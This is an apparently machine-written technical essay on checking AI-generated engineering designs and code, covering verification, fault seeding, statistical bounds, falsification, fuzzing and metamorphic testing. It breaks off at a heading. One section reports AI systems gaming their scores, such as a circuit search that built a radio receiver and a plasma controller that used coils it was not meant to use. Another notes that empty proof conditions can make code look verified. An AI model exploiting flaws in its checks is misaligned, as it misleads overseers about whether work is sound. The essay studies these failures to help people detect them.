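Nobody can work through 10,000 brackets by hand, but a program can compare every bracket's bolt forces with the specified load, and an engineer can work through a few fully. The team should also test some real parts, because checking that the forces balance can't detect effects the simulation leaves out, such as bolts loosening.

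### Proving properties of generated software

For software, a verifier can sometimes prove that a property holds for every case in a model of the program, which no set of examples can do. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system called Forge to do this for robot-control code written by Claude Opus 4.8. The language model writes Java in a restricted style. Forge extracts a state machine from the code, which lists the robot's modes and the events that switch between them, and three verifiers examine the result:

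- Dafny checks that each switch between modes meets its contract, meaning the conditions that must hold before and after it.
- FDR4 looks for deadlocks, where no event can move the robot out of a mode, and for endless internal loops.
- Isabelle proves that stated conditions always hold and that every mode has an available operation.

Forge turns each failure into an instruction for the model, which then edits the code. Wei and colleagues tried it on a ground robot (23 requirements), the safety controller of an underwater vehicle (51) and a robot that searches for gas leaks (81). They also ran it with less feedback.

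| Feedback to the model | Runs | Runs that passed all three verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 30 | 0 |
| Compiler and extraction errors only | 15 | 0 |
| Verifier failures as well | 15 | 15 |

The 15 successful runs took two or three rounds each. The zero in the first row is partly due to simpler problems, since 11 of those 30 programs did not compile. The middle row is better evidence for the verifiers, because all of that code compiled and produced a usable model before failing at least one proof.

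Wei and colleagues treat the language model as a source of drafts and argue that proof should stay outside it. Engineers can keep using Java, and the verifiers produce types of evidence that safety standards already recognise. The team presents this as a step towards certification, which also requires validated requirements and qualified tools.

In an early version of Forge, some of the conditions to prove were just "true", which any program satisfies. The researchers wrote stronger conditions and added an audit that flags empty ones. Without the audit, a first draft could have counted as verified even though the verifiers had proved nothing about it.

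A failed proof doesn't always mean the design is unsafe. The gas robot's final mode contained no code, which was harmless. Dafny and FDR4 passed it, but Isabelle rejected it until the model added an idle action.

The main limit is that the verifiers prove only what someone has stated. Suppose a robot is required to turn when it is half a metre from an obstacle, but it needs two metres to stop. Code that turns at half a metre would pass. Forge also checks that every requirement has some code attached, which reveals missing code but not incorrect code. Nobody has yet proved that the extracted state machine is always equivalent to the Java code it came from.

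### Building a requirement into the generator

Another option is to make the generator itself obey a requirement. *HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) does this for flow-matching models, which turn noise into a design as t goes from 0 to 1. The user writes the requirement as h(x) ≤ 0, where x is the finished design. For spanner clearance, h could be the volume of metal inside the forbidden cylinders.

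At each step, the program estimates where the current path will end. If the half-finished design is x_t and the learned velocity is v, the estimate is x_t + (1 − t)v. The program then searches for an endpoint that satisfies h ≤ 0, scores well on any other goal the user has set, and requires little change to the path. It steers the path towards that endpoint. At t = 1 the path is complete, so the endpoint is the finished design and the requirement holds. Li and colleagues prove this for any requirement that at least one design can satisfy.

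Earlier methods forced half-finished samples, as well as the final one, to satisfy the requirement. Li and colleagues argue that this is needlessly strict, since users see only the final sample, and that it can block better results. In 50 simulated trials, a robot arm had to reach a target past obstacles, some of which were not in its training data. The arm avoided all the obstacles in every trial with HardFlow, in 76% with the best rival method and in 6% without guidance. In a maze, the success rate was 100% with HardFlow and 2% without guidance. Planning a path for the arm took 0.19 seconds with HardFlow and 0.06 seconds without guidance. WebWire's *New method enables AI for safety-critical situations*, a press release from September 2026, presents the method as a way to keep a generator's creativity while enforcing non-negotiable requirements.

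In the robot experiments, h also included a model of how the arm moves, which the researchers had fitted to the training data. The proof guarantees that the path is safe according to that model. If the arm picked up something heavy and began to move differently, the planned path would still satisfy h, but the arm might not follow it.

The bracket team could use HardFlow to guarantee spanner clearance, but only after someone had identified the need for it. Stress would be harder to guarantee because the program has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and a two-hour simulation each time would take too long. The team would have to use a surrogate instead, so the guarantee would be only as reliable as the surrogate's predictions.

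### Planting faults

So far the bracket team has no evidence that its checks would catch a bad bracket. The team can get some through fault seeding, which means planting known faults in good designs, running the checks and counting how many faults the checks catch. Software engineers call a similar technique mutation testing.

The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study checked the tests by recreating earlier failures and confirming that the relevant tests failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said.

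Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, planted 124 security faults in 31 chip designs, four in each. They first confirmed that every fault could occur with legal inputs, changed the chip's visible output and differed from the other three in the same design. A good check would look bad if it missed a planted fault that had no effect. They then ran a simple test generator that used a fixed template and no AI.

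| Length of test | Faults caught, out of 124 |
|---|---|
| 32 steps | 36 (29%) |
| 64 steps | 75 (60%) |
| 128 steps | 78 (63%) |

Doubling the test length from 64 to 128 steps caught only three more faults, and 46 still escaped. To catch a fault, a test has to trigger it and flag the resulting output as wrong. Running the same kind of test for longer can trigger more faults, but it doesn't improve the test's ability to flag wrong output.

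Xiao and colleagues also wanted to measure how many faults AI-written test plans would catch. They requested 1,860 plans, and the AI provider's system accepted 1,857 responses as correctly formatted, but only nine were valid for the software that had to run them. That software enforced a rule about resetting the chip that the researchers had left out of their instructions to the models, and their own sample plan broke it. They published no detection rate for the AI plans because a low figure would have reflected this mistake rather than the models' ability.

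Their trial run had tested only the format. The bracket team can avoid this kind of waste by sending one sound bracket and one faulty one through the whole process, from drawing to final report, before starting a large batch.

For the full test, the team could take 50 sound brackets and make faulty copies, with a rib cut short, a lug 20% too thin, a missing fillet or metal blocking the spanner. They should vary the size of each fault. Some meshing programs merge points that lie very close together, so a tiny gap between rib and plate can disappear and the solver will treat the rib as attached. Testing gaps of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 mm would show the size at which this starts to happen. The team should also run the checks on the sound originals to measure the false alarm rate.

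The team should plant errors in the analysis too, such as a load half the correct size. The force-balance check will catch that error only if it compares the bolt forces with the load in the original specification. If it compares them with the load in the solver's input file, both numbers will be half what they should be and the check will pass.

A check can also stop working later. On the healthcare platform, one audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and a separate report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. The bracket team should count a missing result as a failure and include a few faulty brackets in every batch to confirm that the checks still flag them.

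Someone other than the author of the checks should choose which faults to plant, because the author will tend to choose the ones the checks were written to catch. Even then, the detection rate applies only to the kinds of fault in the test, as with the 120 pilot failures.

A list from outside the project can sometimes reveal a missing check, which fault seeding can't do. Ferris and Bonilla compared the healthcare platform's checks with 84 items from three public lists of security weaknesses and the US health-privacy rules, none of which the project had used to build its checks. The existing checks covered 69 items (82%). The other 15 were well known to security specialists but had no check. The bracket team could make the same comparison with accident reports and maintenance manuals, which might mention problems such as a bolt that mechanics can't reach. Matching an item to a check shows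 only that the check exists, so the team would still have to plant a fault to see whether it works.

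## What a fixed set of test cases can and cannot show

By planting faults, the bracket team can measure how well its checks catch known kinds of problems, but the 10,000 brackets that passed may have other kinds. To look for these, the team could pick 300 of the brackets at random and analyse each one fully, with fine simulations, a trial assembly and an engineer's inspection. If all 300 are sound, that is good news, but it rules out less than most people would expect.

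### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a share p of the generator's designs is dangerous. A random design is safe with probability 1 − p, so n random designs are all safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

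With 300 clean designs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so about 100 of the 10,000 brackets could still be dangerous. In fact five are, and a random sample of 300 misses all five about 86% of the time (0.97^5), because it misses any particular bracket 97% of the time.

| Random brackets analysed | Bound if all are safe | Chance of including any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 41% |
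| 3,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 4,500 | 0.07% | 95% |

Showing that fewer than one design in 10,000 is dangerous takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, and the team has only a third that many brackets. If each test took two hours, as the stent simulations do, the full set would take nearly seven years of computing. Methods that use severity scores can need far fewer samples, but they require more information from each test than whether the design passed.

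The 95% means that if 1% or more of the designs were dangerous, a sample of 300 would contain no dangerous ones at most one time in 20. The probability that the share is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the team had reason to believe before testing.

If one of the 300 is dangerous, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%. But the team has also discovered a kind of failure it didn't know about, and can write a check for it.

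### Software that must almost never fail

The same formula underlies a well-known negative result about software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs such as flight controls, whose chance of failure in a 10-hour flight might have to be below one in a billion. They assumed that each input has the same small chance of causing a failure. A program that just meets the target would then fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

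Engineers had hoped to get around this by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six recorded bug fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

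*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer who started with no opinion about its reliability should believe it has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failing. For another t₀ hours, that chance is only 50%. Applied to the brackets, the rule gives a 3% chance (300/10,000) that the other 9,700 are all safe.

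According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software but also warns that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A bracket generator needs fewer tests than a flight controller to meet the same target, because it produces relatively few outputs, while a flight controller may process ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could meet the target after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, but the generator's tests take hours.

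### Starting with more than ignorance

The obvious reply is that nobody starts with no opinion. A team may know that the same methods have worked before, that similar products have run for years, or that someone has proved part of the design correct. Littlewood and Strigini's full formula includes such knowledge:

chance of surviving another t hours = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

The numbers a and b describe what the observer believed before the test. When a is 1, prior evidence has the same effect as b extra hours of testing without a failure.

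Suppose the bracket team believes that its generator either never makes a dangerous bracket or makes one in every 1,000. If the team considers these equally likely, it needs about 2,900 clean tests to become 95% sure that the generator never makes one. If good evidence has already made the team 90% sure, it needs only about 750.

The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on every previous project. If the observer starts from ignorance, the chance that the method succeeds again after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure, far above one in a billion. They also worked through a case in which a team can test a program for only a thousand hours but wants to claim that it will probably run for a million. To make that claim, the team essentially has to believe it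 before testing starts.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited that work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and objected to readers who had taken it to set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that combining different kinds of evidence can support a stronger claim. They also noted that a proof is evidence that a program has no faults, which is different from evidence that it fails rarely. By 2011, cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, and the main doubt was then more likely to be whether the test equipment and the oracle were right.

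For AI, the most useful prior evidence, an understanding of how the system works, is often missing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that confidence in critical software usually comes from this understanding, with tests as only part of the case. Nobody understands a large learned model in that way, so its developers rely on testing it from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby say gives "very low confidence".

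That is more of a problem for trusting the generator than for trusting a bracket it designed. Engineers understand how metal behaves, so they can load the bracket well beyond what it will carry in use, and if it holds, they have good reason to expect it to hold under normal loads. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software lacks this continuity, because it can fail on one combination of inputs and work on all the neighbouring ones. A generated control program is therefore harder to trust than a generated bracket when both have passed the same number of tests.

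A physical argument can sometimes replace the statistics. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is much stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. HardFlow could give the bracket team the same kind of argument for one hazard by guaranteeing spanner clearance during generation.

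### Where a fixed test set goes wrong

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of what people will use, the verdict on each test is correct, and the generator stays the same. A fixed test set, which a team chooses in advance and reuses, tends to violate all three conditions.

People usually write test cases instead of sampling them. The 500 load cases that Berger and colleagues used were variations on only 20. If a generator had passed all 500, the formula would give a bound of 0.6%. But if failure depends mainly on the type of load case, the 500 cases amount to only 20 independent tests, and the bound is about 14%. Even the 14% bound holds only if the 20 cases are typical of what customers order. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another.

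The company's choice of bracket causes another sampling problem. Suppose it shortlists the 100 lightest brackets, and these include all five dangerous ones. Then 5% of the brackets it might build are dangerous, compared with 0.05% of the whole batch. A random sample of 300 from the batch would include only about three shortlisted brackets. The team would do better to analyse all 100 shortlisted brackets, which would also take only a third as much work.

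Wrong verdicts also weaken the bound. If the full analysis recognises only 80% of dangerous designs, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), or 1.25% for 300 clean brackets, which the team can accept. But if the analysis can't recognise a failure at all, as with a crimping problem in the two-hour stent simulation, no number of tests can provide a bound. This is the main reason a fixed test set can't rule out unanticipated failures.

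Updating the language model, retraining it or editing its instructions changes the generator, so earlier test results describe only the old version. Engineers may also change the generator in response to the test itself. Suppose a generator fails on 5% of all specifications, and on about 15 of a fixed set of 300. The engineers change it until all 300 pass. The formula now gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but if the changes helped only with those 15 cases, the generator still fails on about 5% of new specifications.

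A correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that, for safety-critical software, the only way to gain confidence in a correction seems to be another long run without failures.

Even without correcting anything, a team can get a clean result by testing enough versions of a generator. If 1% of a generator's designs are dangerous, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. If the team tests 20 equally dangerous versions and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The team would naturally choose that version and report its result.

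A fixed test set is useful for confirming that old failures have not come back and for comparing two versions of the generator on identical tasks. But to estimate a failure rate, the team needs new random specifications each time it changes the generator, and it should report how many versions it tried.

### When the search aims at the check

A generator or optimiser that uses a check's result to improve its designs can select among them thousands of times. If the check has an error, the search tends to end up with the designs whose results the error improves most.

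A surrogate might predict the peak stress of 10,000 brackets with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5%. If all the brackets actually have the same peak stress, the lowest prediction will be about 19% too low on average, because a search for the lowest stress selects the largest underestimate among the 10,000 predictions. Testing the surrogate on random brackets would not reveal this, because it is quite accurate for a typical bracket.

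*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Many of these systems exploited a flaw in a score or a simulator. In one account, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time. The program built each candidate from real transistors and switches, measured its output for two milliseconds and scored it.

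One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its output frequency was jumping around. The search had produced a radio receiver that used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The circuit depended on those computers for a signal to amplify, and it scored well because their signals were steady enough for two milliseconds.

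In another case, researchers trained a neural network to control the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which impressed the physicists until they saw that it was using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, putting a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. They feared that this might eventually break the machine and asked the researchers not to do it again. The researchers then retrained the network without access to those coils. Human engineers knew not to use the coils that way, so nobody had thought to write it down as a requirement.

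A learned simulator has the same weakness as a surrogate. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. The agent found ways to move that stopped the imitation monsters from firing. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a strategy fails in the actual game, usually because it leads to situations unlike the training data, where the network's predictions are wrong.

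Dharna and colleagues chose these accounts because they were surprising, and many involve games, so the collection doesn't show how often engineering generators exploit their checks. They are still evidence that a check can seem sound until a better search finds a flaw in it. In the game NetHack, one agent earned credit for reaching a character deep in a dungeon by eating something that made it hallucinate the character on the first level, a trick earlier agents had never found. A bracket team that switches to a more capable generator should therefore retest its old checks.

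The team should also keep at least one good analysis away from the generator and use it only on finished designs. If the engineers use its results to improve the generator, the analysis becomes another optimization target, and they need a new independent one. They can also use tests that adapt to the generator's weaknesses instead of fixed ones.

### The AI Engineer

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Engineer, a language-model agent that designed a floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The agent turns a written brief into a starting shape, uses topology optimisation to decide where the steel should go, and scales the result up to the required power. An optimiser then adjusts the diameter and thickness of the tubes to save weight within limits on tilt, strength, resonance and fatigue. Simulations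 test the foundation in wind and waves. If a solver crashes or a design breaks a limit, the agent changes something and tries again.

Yu and colleagues compared the AI design with TuQiang, a foundation of the same power that took more than 200 people two years to develop. The AI design used 8.1% less steel (255.5 tonnes per megawatt instead of 278) and cost 8.1% less (18,197 yuan per kilowatt instead of 19,800).

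They then sent the design to the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, one about the basic design and its stability, one about strength and fatigue, and one about the moorings and extreme weather. The researchers responded with further analyses and revised the design, and the society granted Approval in Principle. This confirms that a concept meets the relevant rules and is ready for detailed design.

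That is a real achievement, because an outside panel examined a complete set of drawings and calculations, and the agent's records made it possible to trace any questioned number to the step that produced it. Yu and colleagues state that the certificate doesn't replace detailed design, inspection during construction or final approval, and that the effects of breaking waves still need tests in a wave tank or simulations that take an enormous amount of computation.

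Sending every candidate design to a classification society would cost too much, so the agent has an internal reviewer, a formula that scores each candidate in a few minutes. The formula combines five scores out of 100: steel use (30% of the total), cost (25%), and capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life (15% each). The search stops only when a design scores at least 85 overall and at least 60 on each of the five.

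Yu and colleagues based the formula on 11 real floating wind projects. They also scored those projects against classification rules. The formula's scores and the rule-based scores had a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 would mean an identical order, and differed by 3.9 points on average. The highest-scoring AI design, which scored 91, then received its certificate. Yu and colleagues conclude from these results that the system can explore thousands more designs and rely on the internal reviewer for routine decisions.

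The formula mostly measures whether a design is economical. A foundation with the lowest permitted score for fatigue life and full marks for everything else would get 94, three points more than the winner. Strength, stability and moorings, which took up much of the experts' review, are not among the five scores. The system covers many of these issues through the solver's limits, which a design must also satisfy. The evidence for safety therefore comes mainly from the solver, and a high score adds little to it.

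The comparison with the 11 projects has several weaknesses:

- Yu and colleagues produced both sets of scores themselves and tested the formula on the same projects they had used to develop it.
- If the correlation comes from 11 pairs of scores, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. It may not, because they also report close agreement for 89% of projects, which is impossible with 11 (ten out of 11 is 91%). The figure would fit 49 of the 55 individual scores.
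- All 11 were serious engineering projects. Without some dangerous designs in the comparison, nobody can calculate the formula's detection rate.
- The threshold of 85 is the 90th percentile among reference projects that had passed regulatory review. About nine in ten approved projects therefore scored below it, so the threshold doesn't separate designs that would pass from designs that would fail.

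The certificate is a single test. By the same 95% convention as before, one pass is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 5% among designs above the threshold, because a design chosen at random would then still pass one time in 20. Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives a method with one success in one attempt an expected success rate of two-thirds, which is far too low for screening thousands of designs without further review.

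Even the 5% figure is optimistic, because the researchers sent the top-scoring design rather than one chosen at random, and it may be better than a design that barely reaches 85. They also revised it in response to the experts' questions, so the original version, which scored 91, might not have passed.

Further searching could make the reviewer less reliable as well. The formula rewards designs that use less steel, and the simulations don't fully capture breaking waves. Steel that matters only when a wave breaks against the foundation could therefore seem unnecessary, and a search through thousands of designs would have many chances to remove it.

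To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the designs above the threshold would pass, Yu and colleagues would need all 59 of a random sample to win approval without revision (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). That many formal applications may cost too much. It would be cheaper to have independent engineers review a mixture of designs from above and below the threshold, some with planted faults, without seeing the scores. The results would show whether the formula's scores distinguish good foundations from dangerous ones.

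## Searching deliberately for designs that fail

A search uses each test result to choose the next test, while random sampling picks brackets regardless of earlier results. If a bracket comes close to failing under a sideways load, the next test can push further in that direction. A search can find failures with far fewer tests than random sampling, but the results don't show how common those failures are.

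### What a search can change

The bracket team can vary four things.

| What varies | Example | What a failure usually points to |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | Bolts closer together than usual | A kind of request the generator handles badly |
| The random seed or starting noise | The same specification 1,000 times | A rare bad design for an ordinary request |
| Loads and surroundings of a finished design | A load 40° from vertical | A weakness in that design |
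| Solver settings | A finer mesh | An error in the analysis |

It helps to change one thing at a time, because a failure that appears after both the specification and the mesh change could come from either.

The tailgate generator described earlier starts from noise, a set of 13 random numbers that an optimiser can adjust directly to look for bad designs. The optimiser can also reach noise that the generator would essentially never draw by chance, so the team should check how probable the noise was before worrying about the design. An agent has no equivalent set of numbers, so the team can only run it repeatedly.

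### Falsification

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review search methods for machines such as cars and aircraft. They use "falsification" for a search for any case that breaks a safety requirement. For a bracket, it could work like this:

1. State a requirement, such as "the stress at this fillet stays below 200 megapascals".
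2. Turn it into a severity score. Here that is the margin, 1 − stress/200, which is negative when the bracket breaks the requirement.
3. Choose what to vary, and over what range.
4. Run the solver, and let an optimiser use the result to pick inputs that should lower the margin.
5. Stop when the margin drops below zero or the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the specification lists two loads of equal size, one vertical and one horizontal. The vertical load produces a stress of 160 megapascals at the fillet and the horizontal one produces 140, so the bracket passes. In a linear analysis, the same load at an angle θ from vertical produces 160 cos θ + 140 sin θ. An optimiser that starts at vertical, with a margin of 0.20, would find margins of 0.09 at 10°, 0.01 at 20° and −0.04 at 30°. The worst angle is 41°, where the stress reaches 213 megapascals, and a fixed test set with only the two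 listed loads would miss it.

If only one angle varied, the team could test it every few degrees. But testing every combination of six variables with ten values each would take a million runs, so the team needs an optimiser.

An optimiser can get stuck at an input that is worse than its neighbours but still safe. Simulated annealing can help because it sometimes accepts a step in the wrong direction. It accepts a step that raises the margin by d with probability exp(−βd), so a larger β makes such steps rarer. Corso and colleagues also warn that when a score combines several quantities, the one with the largest numbers can dominate. The team could divide each margin by its own limit, as above, or run a separate search for each requirement.

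If each solver run takes two hours, the team may want to search on a surrogate. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a system that uses a surrogate to pick likely failures and corrects its predictions with results from actual tests. The system still depends on how good the initial surrogate is.

A search can also end up among designs where the surrogate is wrong. In *WingBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents search for better wings, one agent noticed that its optimiser was finding wings with over-optimistic predictions. It added a penalty based on distance from its source data, and the score from the flow solver rose slightly, from 33.15 to 33.40. In a search for failures, the surrogate will miss weak brackets if it is too optimistic and raise false alarms if it is too pessimistic. The team should check every predicted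 failure with the solver, and also run the solver on some cases that the surrogate rates as safe.

### Fuzzing

Software testers use fuzzing to find inputs that crash a program. They take inputs that work, change them at random in large numbers and watch what happens. In coverage-guided fuzzing, they keep any input that makes the program run a part of its code that no earlier input reached, and then mutate that one further. The bracket team could adapt the method:

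1. Collect 50 specifications that produce sound brackets.
2. Make random changes, such as moving a bolt hole, setting a load to zero or entering a value exactly at its limit.
3. Run the generator and the quick checks on each result.
4. Keep any specification that causes a crash, a failed check or a new type of design, and mutate it again.

Fuzzing needs fast tests and an automatic way to detect failures. It would be impractical with tests that take two hours each, so the team would use it with the faster geometry checks. It misses any fault that neither causes a crash nor fails a check.

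Many mutated specifications will make no sense, but they are still useful. If a customer asks for two bolt holes in the same place, the generator should reject the request. If it returns a normal-looking bracket instead, it has a fault. The flow model of de Campos and colleagues has this fault, since it returns normal-looking designs for impossible combinations of lift and drag.

Some evidence suggests that using earlier results to choose the next test helps find failures. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) reports that choosing questions for AI meeting assistants this way found 2.5 times as many failures per question as choosing them at random. The paper compares this to the gap between random testing and coverage-guided fuzzing. The factor could be quite different for brackets.

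Where the search starts also matters. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the most difficult tasks and, if those reveal no failures, recommends spreading tests evenly over all possible inputs. For brackets, the difficult tasks might combine heavy loads with little space. But a part can also fail on an easy task, so the team should reserve some of its tests to spread evenly.

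### Adaptive stress testing

Any bracket breaks under a large enough load, so falsification may return failures that would never happen in practice. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure instead. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe it for systems that change over time. The simulator has to be able to reset, to advance one step and report how probable that step was, and to detect when a run has ended. A learning program then controls the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors:

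1. Reset the simulation.
2. At each step, choose a disturbance and subtract points for how improbable it is, using the negative logarithm of its probability.
3. If the run ends in a failure, subtract nothing more. If it ends without one, subtract a very large number.
4. Repeat many times, favouring choices that led to higher scores.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is the most probable one. Suppose a bolt comes loose after two jolts that each have a 10% chance, or after one jolt with a 0.1% chance. If everything else is equal, the first path lowers the score by 4.6 points and the second lowers it by 6.9, so the program should settle on the two smaller jolts.

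In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to the first instruction, and in one, a pilot therefore began to climb from below the other aircraft. They passed their findings to the development team.

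The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a near collision. It is not a collision rate, because the encounters started from positions likely to cause trouble and the search chose how the pilots flew. A separate evaluation of another prototype, with about six million simulated encounters, put the probability of a near collision at 0.017%, roughly a thousand times lower. It is also unclear whether near collisions were impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search failed to find them.

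Finding the most likely failure is useful because its probability is an upper limit for every other single failure, although many less likely failures can add up to a larger risk. Koren and colleagues caution that the search can get stuck on a failure that isn't the most likely, and that it needs accurate models of everything in the scenario. For the bracket, the team would need to know how often each level of vibration occurs. The method would suit a bolt that loosens over a flight. For a single steady load, falsification with a penalty for improbable loads is simpler.

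Lee and colleagues also developed a version that runs two systems in parallel and rewards failures that occur in the new system but not in the old one. If the company already has a bracket with a good service record, the team could look for vibration that loosens a bolt on the generated bracket but not on the old one.

### Quality-diversity search

Once falsification has found the weak angle at 41°, it may go on to return 40°, 42° and 43°. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the worst case from each region of a map. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MAP-Elites, which the team could use as follows:

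1. Choose features that should differ between failures, such as load direction and lug thickness, and divide them into a grid.
2. Analyse some random cases and place each in its cell.
3. Pick a stored case at random, change it slightly and analyse the result.
4. Store the new case if its cell is empty or if its margin is lower than that of the case already there.
5. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

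Quality-diversity search produces a map of a design's weak spots, which gives engineers a better idea of what to fix than 50 copies of the same failure. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) uses this search to evolve terrain on which walking robots fail in many different ways.

There may be much left to find even when a map is nearly full, as Shihab and Afrin (2026) show in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They study AI models that score reasoning, but they also ran MAP-Elites on an artificial map of 576 cells, where they knew how severe every failure was. They counted each cell as repaired once the search had reached it, then measured the severity of the worst failure left on a scale where 1 is the severity of the worst failure on the original map.

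| Tests | Cells reached | Worst failure left |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |

Raising the share of cells reached from 55% to 82% made no difference to the worst remaining failure. Shihab and Afrin prove that this share can never guarantee a limit on how severe that failure is, because a single missed cell may contain it.

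A guarantee about untested cases requires a limit on how quickly severity can change. At the fillet in the earlier example, stress changes by less than 4 megapascals per degree of load angle. If the team tests every 5°, every angle is within 2.5° of a test, so the stress at an untested angle can't exceed the highest tested stress by more than 10 megapascals. This argument works for one smoothly varying stress, but not for buckling or a slipping bolt, where a tiny change can have a sudden effect.

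The method also needs many tests. At two hours each, the 2,000 tests in the table would take more than five months. The method can miss failures that differ in a feature the map doesn't include, and the case stored in a cell may not be the worst one there.

### Metamorphic testing

The search methods above need a severity score, which is only as accurate as the solver that calculates it. Metamorphic testing can expose solver errors without a known right answer. The tester runs one case, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, runs it again and compares the two results. One example is the earlier test of doubling a load to see whether the movement doubles.

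*Experience in engineering of scientific software* (2020) reports using metamorphic testing on software that plans the operation of oil pipelines, where correct answers were almost impossible to get. The paper distinguishes metamorphic testing, which is used to find results that change in a way they shouldn't, from sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly a result depends on each input.

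Three relations would be useful for the bracket.

**Mirrored loads should give equally safe designs.** If the bolt pattern and the space around the bracket are symmetrical, a load from the left is as easy to carry as the same load from the right. The generator starts from random noise, so the two brackets don't have to be mirror images, and the team has to compare many of each. Suppose 1 of 200 designs for a left-hand load is too weak, compared with 9 of 200 for a right-hand load. If the true failure rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the team should investigate. One possible cause is training data that contains mostly left-hand brackets.

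**A heavier load must not raise a fixed design's margin.** If the margin rises, the solver may have ignored the new load or stopped before it reached a solution. The design has to be fixed because a generator that receives a heavier load may reasonably return a thicker bracket with a larger margin. The team should increase all the loads in the same proportion, because a load increased alone may partly cancel another, and the margin can then rise even when the solver is working correctly.

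**Stress at a smooth point should settle as the mesh is refined.** The invented figures below show stress in megapascals at two points.

| Element size | Smooth fillet | Sharp inner corner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 171 | 210 |
| 2 mm | 186 | 288 |
| 1 mm | 190 | 395 |
| 0.5 mm | 191 | 541 |

At the fillet, the changes shrink from 15 to 4 to 1, so the true value is probably just above 191. At the corner, the stress grows by about 37% each time the elements halve in size, and it will never settle because the elastic stress at a perfectly sharp right-angled corner is infinite in theory. The relation therefore applies only to smooth points. But if the stress keeps growing in this way at a point that should be smooth, the generator may have left out a fillet.

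Remeshing can also show whether a reported improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's best stent design reduced the target strain by 32%, and Starostina and colleagues found that rebuilding and remeshing the same design changed the score by far less.

A violated relation shows that something is wrong, but the team still has to find out whether the fault is in the generator, the mesh or the solver. Someone also has to come up with the relations. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) used language-model agents to derive them from written specifications and tried this on a simulated oil-cooling system.

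### Language models that propose the tests

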